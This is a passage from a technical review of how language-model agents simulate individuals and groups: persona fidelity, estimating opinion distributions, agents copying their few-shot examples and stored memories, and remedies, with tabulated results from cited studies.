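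Giving the model a longer history produced no clear improvement. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on each person's chat with one partner and tested it on the same person's chat with the other partner. The fine-tuned models did better, but levelled off after about three sessions of history, roughly three days of chat. The published graph shows this for only one speaker, so three sessions is not a general limit.

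Fine-tuning mainly improved style. After it, 62% of messages matched the real person in whether they asked for clarification or followed up a point, up from 40%. The average error in empathy fell from 1.80 to 1.24 on a six-point scale. Overlap in wording stayed at 0.14. Similarity in meaning rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but this gain came entirely from one speaker and was not statistically significant.

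The model could represent the person well and still match the content poorly, because the next message may be about a lunch that nobody could have predicted from earlier chats. Lee and colleagues didn't ask a friend of the speaker to make the same predictions, so it's unclear how much better a model could do.

The style may have improved for another reason. Untuned models tend to show too much empathy, and training on anyone's casual messages might correct that. To find out whether the models learned about the individual, the researchers would have needed to train some of them on a stranger's chats.

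Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, made this kind of comparison using descriptions instead of raw examples. A model read a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and described the user's behaviour, such as how they phrased requests and reacted to mistakes. GPT-5.4 mini then played one of 147 users on a fixed task. It received either no description of behaviour, one of a different user, one based on the simulated user's other conversation, or one based on the conversation it was meant to reproduce.

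Even a description of a stranger made the simulation more faithful than no description did, probably because it showed how people in general talk to assistants. A description based on the user's other conversation helped more than a stranger's with every description-writing model that Mehri and colleagues had trained, but the extra benefit was modest. A description based on the target conversation worked much better, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because that description can include what the user went on to do.

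A related test suggests that a single conversation shows some of a person's habits, but that a model may miss them among the details of the task. GPT-5.4 mini read a conversation and had to pick another by the same user from four candidates. It was right 44% of the time with the full text, compared with 25% by chance. When it read behaviour descriptions instead of the text, it was right 39% of the time if an untrained model wrote them and 51% if the best trained model did.

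### How a group's answers are distributed

When a model simulates a group, each example can summarize many people's answers. A researcher might tell the model that 69% of young adults have heard a lot about driverless cars, 17% a little and 13% nothing, then ask how the same group would answer a related question. These percentages contain far more information about the group than one person's reply.

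Meister and colleagues used examples of this kind in 2024. For most questions, they found the ten most similar questions, then kept the five whose answers differed most, so that the model couldn't simply copy a near-duplicate. The table shows how far the percentages that two models of that time estimated directly were from the real answers, measured by total variation distance. The questions cover American opinion, Americans' interest in reading particular books, and opinion in other countries. Meister and colleagues did not report a score without the group's name for opinion in other countries.

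| Questions | Model | No group named | Group named | Group and five examples | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion | GPT-4 | 0.400 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.381 |
| US opinion | Claude Opus | 0.452 | 0.238 | 0.146 | 0.381 |
| Books | GPT-4 | 0.230 | 0.248 | 0.208 | 0.223 |
| Books | Claude Opus | 0.210 | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.223 |
| Global opinion | GPT-4 | – | 0.319 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
| Global opinion | Claude Opus | – | 0.275 | 0.208 | 0.486 |

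Examples helped most where the group's name gave the model little information. GPT-4 already estimated American opinion fairly well from the name, and the examples barely changed its score. The examples cut its error on global opinion by about a quarter.

On books, naming the group made both models worse, and the examples did little more than undo this. The models seem to have relied on a stereotype that Democrats read a lot. Averaged over five models, 25% of simulated Democrats were very likely to read a given book, compared with 12% of real ones, and 13% were very unlikely to, compared with 33%. The five examples greatly reduced this error, presumably because they showed how few people want to read most books.

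The examples also helped crowd workers who made the same estimates. For groups they didn't belong to, their average error fell from 0.322 to 0.278 on US opinion and from 0.273 to 0.237 on books. So some of the improvement comes from the information itself, whether a person or a model uses it.

### Describing and sampling

A model that can describe a group's answers may still be unable to produce them one at a time. In Meister and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did worse when it wrote out 30 sample answers than when it stated the percentages. The gap was about twice as large for Claude Opus, whose error rose by 44%.

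The gap persists in later work, and it is wider when each answer comes from a separate request. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put 100 US opinion questions to GPT-4o. The pooled answers of 100 demographic personas were a distance of 0.46 from the real distribution, compared with 0.22 for a single request for the percentages without personas.

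The personas' answers varied too little. Jang and colleagues asked the same persona some questions 50 times each, and in 57% of cases got the same answer every time. Each persona consisted of six demographic facts, which fit many people who disagree with one another, so its answers should vary more than one real person's might. GPT-4o is poor at choosing at random even without a persona. When the researchers asked it for a random number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of replies.

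Examples don't solve this problem. In a simpler test, Jang and colleagues told the model the exact distribution to follow and asked for one answer at a time. The average distance from that distribution was 0.52 without examples and 0.50 with them. The distance fell to 0.03 when the model listed many answers in one reply, presumably because it could balance each answer against the earlier ones, which it can't do across separate requests. Examples of a group's answers can therefore improve a model's estimate for the group without making separate agents vary as the group does.

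Instruction tuning makes the problem worse. On a similar set of tests, the average distance rose from 0.20 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 in the tuned one, and from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the earlier evidence that base models are better at playing individuals.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on Meister and colleagues' three sets of questions. With personas, the average distance between the models' direct estimates and the real answers was 0.288. The probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to the answer options were much further off. The paper's scores imply distances of about 0.55 on US opinion and 0.70 on books, no better than the 0.51 and 0.68 that Meister and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

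Direct estimates also have weaknesses. On the World Values Survey, three open models spread their estimates more evenly over the options than real people spread their answers. This can inflate the models' scores, as it does for random choice. When one model made estimates without being given a country, Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and regions in how closely its answers matched them. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly. The estimates were also no better overall than the answer probabilities at identifying the most common answer, so their advantage was in matching the shape of the distribution.

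The estimates can also be a poor guide to what an agent will do. With personas, the answer that a model gave the highest percentage differed from the one it was most likely to choose on 37% of the questions. Liu and colleagues average the two distributions, weighted so that the model's likely choice usually remains the top answer. This raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6% across the six models, but also increased the average distance from the real answers from 0.288 to 0.338. Combining the distributions makes a model's score more representative of its behaviour without changing that behaviour.

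A designer who needs individual agents could ask the model for the percentages and use a random number generator to assign the answers. Meister and colleagues suggest something similar. This would give each question roughly the right split, but drawing each answer separately would lose the links between a person's opinions, so the same agent might strongly support a party and oppose its policies.

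Jang and colleagues instead keep the personas and vary the order of the options and the wording of the question between requests. This cut the error by 21%, to about 0.36, which is still well above the 0.22 obtained by asking the model for the percentages. Some of the improvement may come from the reordering, which tends to spread a model's answers more evenly across the options whatever the question.

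## When agents copy their examples

In one of the two transcripts in the first-year student's prompt, she blurts out a wrong sale price. If a tutor asks the agent about another sale, it can blurt out the same wrong price, ask the same anxious question, and look very much like a real student. It may stop resembling one when the tutor asks about probability, which neither transcript covers.

An agent copies when it reproduces the content or proportions of its examples more closely than they justify as evidence about the target population. Some reproduction is right, since examples would be useless if the agent ignored them. Copying is hard to detect because real people produced the copied behaviour, so it scores well on most measures of realism when the test resembles the examples. But the agent fails for people and situations the examples don't cover.

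### The copying effect

The first evidence came from simple classification tasks. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) asked two models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, whether product reviews were positive or negative. Each prompt contained labelled examples, one of which had the same text as the review to be classified. Both models repeated that example's label more than 90% of the time when it was right, but GPT-J still repeated it 74% of the time when it was wrong, and GPT-NeoX 82%.

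The results for wrong labels are better evidence of copying, because an accurate model would give the correct label without copying. With ordinary examples, GPT-J classified about 84% of these reviews correctly, so it would have given the wrong label only about 16% of the time without the identical example.

Lyu and colleagues called this the copying effect. Min and colleagues had found that random labels do little harm when the examples are chosen at random. When Lyu and colleagues instead chose the examples most similar to each review, random labels did much more harm. Role-play systems that retrieve the most similar past exchanges choose examples the same way, so mistakes in their stored exchanges may matter a great deal.

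Even with an exact match, GPT-J did not copy the wrong label in about a quarter of cases. Preferences from training can persist despite the examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) swapped the labels in every example, so that positive reviews were labelled negative. The models learned to swap their answers too, but they remained less certain than with normal labels, however many examples the prompt contained.

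Newer models differ in how much they copy. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby example gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another. About a third of the models tended to give the copied answer, a few showed no clear tendency, and the rest tended to give the combined answer. The tendency to combine information was associated with higher accuracy. A designer therefore has to test the particular model that will play the role.

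### Agents that follow their own records

An agent can also add its own past responses to its few-shot memory. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using three agents that all ran mainly on GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer questions about medical records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. For each new task, the agent retrieves the most similar past tasks and its responses to them, and uses these as examples.

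Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more the agent's output resembled the stored outputs, a pattern they call "experience following". The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks usually have similar right answers. A second experiment, with a driving agent, gives better evidence. When the researchers kept the retrieved tasks the same but replaced the stored plans with correct ones, the agent immediately did better, so it must have been using the content of the stored plans, including their errors.

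When the driving agent stored everything it did, the gap between its memory and the corrected one grew over time. An error in one record led to an error in the next task, which the agent then stored as a new example. Xiong and colleagues call this "error propagation".

They compared four rules for what to store, and each agent started with the same memory under every rule. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed successfully.

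| What the agent adds to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs a model judge approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct outputs | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every output lowered the agent's accuracy on medical records from 16.9% to 13.0%, although its memory grew from 100 records to more than 2,400. Storing only correct outputs raised accuracy to 38.9%. The researchers checked each output against the known answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer, but few designers would have those answers in advance.

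The model judge was much less reliable. It approved almost 1,800 of the agent's outputs on medical records, but the agent answered only about 750 of the 2,392 questions correctly, so more than half of the approved outputs must have been wrong. Accuracy was still more than double that with no filter, perhaps because the judge removed the worst failures. The same kind of filter did less for the driving agent, which would have done better with its original memory. For network attacks, the choice of rule mattered little.

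These agents performed tasks with right answers, so applying the results to role-play is an inference. The mechanism should carry over because a role-play agent with a growing few-shot memory also retrieves similar situations and its past responses to them. Suppose the first-year student once slips and explains logarithms, and the system stores that exchange. The system will probably retrieve it for the next question about powers and use it as an example of how she behaves.

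Role-play also makes such errors harder to notice. A simulated student who repeats her mistake may score higher for line-to-line consistency, whereas a wrong answer about a medical record is still wrong when the agent repeats it.

### Evidence from simulated people

Few studies have directly tested whether simulated people copy their examples. In describing the design of *PersonaForge*, Lv and colleagues say that example utterances "collapse diversity" in their simulated users. They replaced the examples with abstract parameters that describe how each personality type behaves. They give no measurements to support the claim, but it is plausible. If a hundred simulated users have the same few sample messages in their prompts, many will write variations on those messages.

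Their training experiment shows a related weakness of recorded behaviour. Training on conversations with the simulator improved their assistant, but training on replays of real users' messages lowered its score slightly, from 76.2 to 75.6. The replayed messages stay the same whatever the assistant says. The comparison somewhat favours the simulator, because simulated users also took part in the final test.

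*Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It used a model to predict how respondents to a US travel survey got around, with five examples in the prompt. When all five examples gave the answer listed as option 2, 82.4% of the simulated respondents gave it too. With no such examples the share was 57.8%, and with randomly selected ones it was 80.0%.

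The choice of examples therefore changed the result by almost 25 percentage points. Including examples made little difference to accuracy overall, which averaged 45.3% across the study's multiple-choice questions with five examples and 44.5% without any. The 25-point shift isn't necessarily due to copying, since an agent should learn something from five examples.

### A test for copying

To decide how far the examples should move an agent, suppose that 60% of a population says yes to a question, and that the model's estimate is also 60% before it sees any examples. Suppose too that this estimate deserves as much weight as ten observed answers, six yes and four no. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) calls this number the prior sample size. If the prompt then adds $n$ randomly chosen examples, of which $k$ say yes, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate:

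$$\hat p=\frac{N_0\,p_0+k}{N_0+n}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original estimate and $N_0$ is the prior sample size. Four yeses in five examples should move the estimate to (6 + 4)/15, or 67%, and one yes in five should move it to (6 + 1)/15, or 47%. An agent that answers yes 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second is copying the proportions of its examples.

A designer gives one group of agents examples with four yeses and another group examples with one yes. The groups should differ by 20 percentage points if the agents weigh the evidence correctly, and by 60 if they copy. With 100 agents in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, which is small enough to distinguish the two results.

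The model's past errors are a reasonable basis for setting the prior sample size. An estimate of 60% that is typically off by 15 points carries as much weight as about ten observations. If it is typically off by only 7 points, it carries as much weight as almost fifty, and five examples should hardly change it.

Agents that always give their most likely answer complicate the test. After four yeses, such an agent says yes every time, even if it has correctly estimated the chance of a yes at 67%. The table shows how often four types of agent would say yes.

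| Yeses in five examples | Weighs the evidence | Weighs it, then gives the likelier answer | Copies the proportions | Copies the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 53% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

When one or four of the examples say yes, an agent that gives the likelier answer responds the same way as one that copies the majority. When two say yes, the evidence still slightly favours yes although most of the examples say no, so the first agent answers yes and the second answers no.

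The same formula applies roughly to the travel survey. Going from no examples of option 2 to five should move the estimate by $5/(5+N_0)$. The observed shift of 24.6 points corresponds to a prior sample size of about 15, so the simulated respondents were not simply copying. However, each one was predicting a particular person's answer, but the formula describes an estimate for a whole population. The researchers had also deliberately chosen one-sided examples, which don't show how common an answer is, and the model had no information about how they were chosen.

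### How models weigh examples

Real models follow Bayes' rule only approximately. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed small open models a series of coin flips and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next one. Before seeing any flips, all the models favoured heads. As they saw more, they updated their predictions roughly as the rule requires, except that they gradually gave less weight to older flips.

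Gupta and colleagues describe this with a factor $\gamma$, which multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence each time a new flip arrives. With a value of 1, earlier flips would keep their full weight. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the version tuned to follow instructions. At 0.47, the latest flip has more weight than all the earlier flips together. This tuning lowered the factor in two of the three models they tested with and without it, and raised the factor in the third.

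If a role-play agent weighed survey examples like this, their order would strongly affect its estimate. In the earlier case of four yeses and one no, with a starting estimate worth ten observations and a factor of 0.47, the estimate is 93% if the no comes first and 47% if it comes last. Coin flips are much simpler than human behaviour, but Kossen and colleagues also found that examples near the end of the prompt have more influence. A designer should therefore vary the order between runs.

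Telling the agent the true percentage may not correct for skewed examples. In the coin experiments, the flips influenced predictions more than a sentence stating how often the coin landed on heads. That sentence influenced instruction-tuned models somewhat more than base models.

### Retrieved examples

The formula assumes that examples are chosen at random, but retrieval picks them for their similarity to the current situation. Retrieved examples can therefore be much weaker evidence about a population than the same number of random ones.

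Several of the nearest examples may come from the same person or session. If the answers in five examples have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they contain about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.7, independent answers. Four yeses among the five should then raise the estimate from 60% to only 63%.

The search can also favour certain responses. Suppose the system computes embeddings from whole exchanges, and the designer wants to know whether a confused student will ask for help. Exchanges in which students ask for help have the wording most similar to the query, so the search finds those and misses exchanges in which students stayed silent. Computing the embedding from the situation alone, without the response, reduces this problem.

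A small set of examples may also contain accidental patterns. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) gave models classification examples in which one class had long texts and the other had short ones. With about eight or more examples, the models generally used length as a clue to the class. An average difference of about three words could be enough. If a simulated student happens to give up only after long questions in the example transcripts, the agent might learn to give up whenever a question is long.

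Retrieval does have an advantage when the target is a narrower group. Five answers from retired nurses are better evidence about another retired nurse than five answers from random adults. The designer then has to compare the agents with retired nurses, because agents that match this group better may match the whole population less well.

### Further checks

The test with yeses and noes works only if the designer can count the answers. For open conversation, the designer can swap the examples, giving the agent another person's transcripts but keeping its persona description. If the agent still matches the original person equally well, it learned nothing specific about that person from the original transcripts. It may still have learned how people talk in general, as agents did from strangers' descriptions in Mehri and colleagues' experiment.

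Shuffling keeps the person's responses but attaches them to the wrong situations. An agent that has learned how the person reacts to criticism or confusion should then score lower. If its scores stay the same, it is probably using the responses only for vocabulary and tone, or the scores don't measure whether a reply fits the situation.

A nearest-example baseline also takes little compute. It finds the stored situation most similar to the current one and returns the recorded response word for word. If an agent scores no higher on realism than this baseline, its score is no evidence that it can do more than look up an answer.

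The most important test is on people and situations that are missing from the agent's examples. New people and new situations should be tested separately, since an agent might generalise to new people in a familiar situation but not to new situations for a familiar person. Randomly splitting a conversation's turns between the agent's memory and the test set tests neither, because one turn can end up in memory and the next in the test.

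*MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test in robot navigation. An agent looked for objects in a simulated warehouse, using records of an expert doing the same task. When it started where the expert had, it succeeded 95% of the time with a full record and 100% with retrieved excerpts. When it started somewhere else, both success rates fell by 48 to 49 percentage points, although the warehouse and the targets hadn't changed.

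With a written summary of the warehouse, the agent had much the same success rate from both starting points. But when the researchers blocked a route, it kept only 39% of its previous success rate, compared with 56–58% with the two kinds of record. An agent that handles one kind of new situation therefore won't necessarily handle another. For example, a simulated customer might respond well to a new product but still repeat an old complaint after the shop has fixed the problem.

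Finally, a designer can use token overlap to measure how much of the agent's wording comes from its examples. The score has to be compared with a human's, because people repeat themselves too. If 10% of a person's words in a new conversation also appear in the stored transcripts, 10% is a sensible target for the agent, and a much higher figure suggests copying.

### Remedies

The natural response to error propagation is to store records selectively. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting stored records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When results were judged against correct answers, this raised accuracy on medical records from 38.9% to 42.7%. A rule that also considered how rarely the agent used a stored record reached 42.9%, with 248 stored records instead of 1,012.

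With the model judge, deleting records based on their results lowered the driving agent's success from 37.0% to 34.0% and the network agent's from 60.7% to 53.1%. Role-play designers have no correct answers to use, so they should be careful about automatic deletion. Storing only recorded human behaviour in the few-shot memory, not the agent's own replies, avoids the problem.

A designer can also choose slightly less similar examples. Lyu and colleagues replaced each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in the source text, and used synonyms of the possible answers as labels. With one way of scoring GPT-J's answers, the two changes together raised its average accuracy on six datasets from 58.5% to 65.8%. The labels were random, so preventing copying could help more than it would with correct labels. A role-play agent could similarly retrieve the exchange next to the closest match in the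 same session, which would show the same person in the same mood without supplying a ready-made answer.

*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) removes the examples from the prompt. The system first has a model compare small groups of real records and list the attributes on which they differ. It merges these lists, labels every record with its attributes, and calculates how often the attributes occur and which ones occur together. It then draws a combination of attributes at random from these statistics and asks a model to write new text that fits them.

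The first test used weather reports that a model had written from real data for ten cities. It measured what share of the following year's real combinations of conditions, such as warm, rainy and cloudy, appeared at least once in newly generated reports. A bare prompt covered 21% of them. Adding all the source reports to the prompt raised coverage to only 24%, although it brought the overall proportions noticeably closer to the real ones. Using sampled attributes covered 68%. Including many varied examples in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the output equally varied.

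Triaridis and colleagues gave simulated users attributes taken from 600 real conversations about coding. They compared the simulated users' behaviour with that in 5,000 other real conversations, which they had sorted into clusters. The table shows the share of those clusters that contained at least one simulated user.

| Simulator | Prompt only | Ready-made persona | Sampled attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
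| GPT-4o | 30% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 59% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39% | 42% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 40% | 36% | 78% |

The attributes were sampled from a list of 84, and a list of 465 worked about equally well. The attributes did more than add random behaviour, which could also cover many clusters, because they moved the proportions of users in each cluster closer to the real ones. Personas from a public collection usually reduced coverage, even though the researchers had picked ones suited to coding. The study didn't test simulated users that were given real conversations as examples, so it doesn't show how much better the attributes are than examples.

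The system can still copy when it chooses attributes. If it bases each choice on all the earlier ones, soon only one real record may match, and the system will reproduce that record's combination of attributes. To avoid this, one version of the sampler ignores the less informative earlier choices when too few records match.

When an agent represents a specific person, an organised profile can replace the raw record. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, rewrote 100 people's survey answers as profiles of their background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate things. Two small GPT-5.4 models predicted the same people's answers to 17 other tasks 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points more accurately with the profiles than with the full survey transcripts. The gain is small, but it suggests that an agent can predict new answers at least as well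 without seeing the exact earlier ones.

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to copy, as the template in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* does. This instruction can make the model less likely to repeat whole phrases, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give the examples.

### When copying is the aim

Some designers want the agent to copy. The simulated-user prompt in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) includes two past dialogues and an instruction to follow their language style. Fans of a fictional character may enjoy hearing her catchphrases again. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) lists other legitimate uses of imitation, such as helping people learn a genre or adapting a text to a particular reader. When the goal is to imitate one person's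 style, that person's writing is the best evidence of it, so staying close to it is reasonable.

This defence works well for copying style but less well for copying content. Someone who writes in short sentences without capital letters probably does so on most subjects, but their opinion of one film reveals little about their opinion of the next. An agent can therefore get the person's voice right and still misrepresent them by repeating their old opinions.

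*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tests how well a model matches an author's style when the content is already set. The model receives several samples of the author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author, then is asked to write that text. Copying whole sentences from the samples would help little, since the new text has different content. The study concludes that models still struggle to imitate everyday authors.

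Recognising a style seems easier. Kossen and colleagues showed models private messages between two of the researchers, labelled by author, and almost all the models could then tell, better than chance, who had written a new message. The messages had never been public, so the models must have learned the difference from the examples.

Studies disagree on whether models can imitate a writer's style well enough to fool authorship software. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* cites one study in which GPT-4o's imitations failed and another in which more strategic attacks with open models succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.
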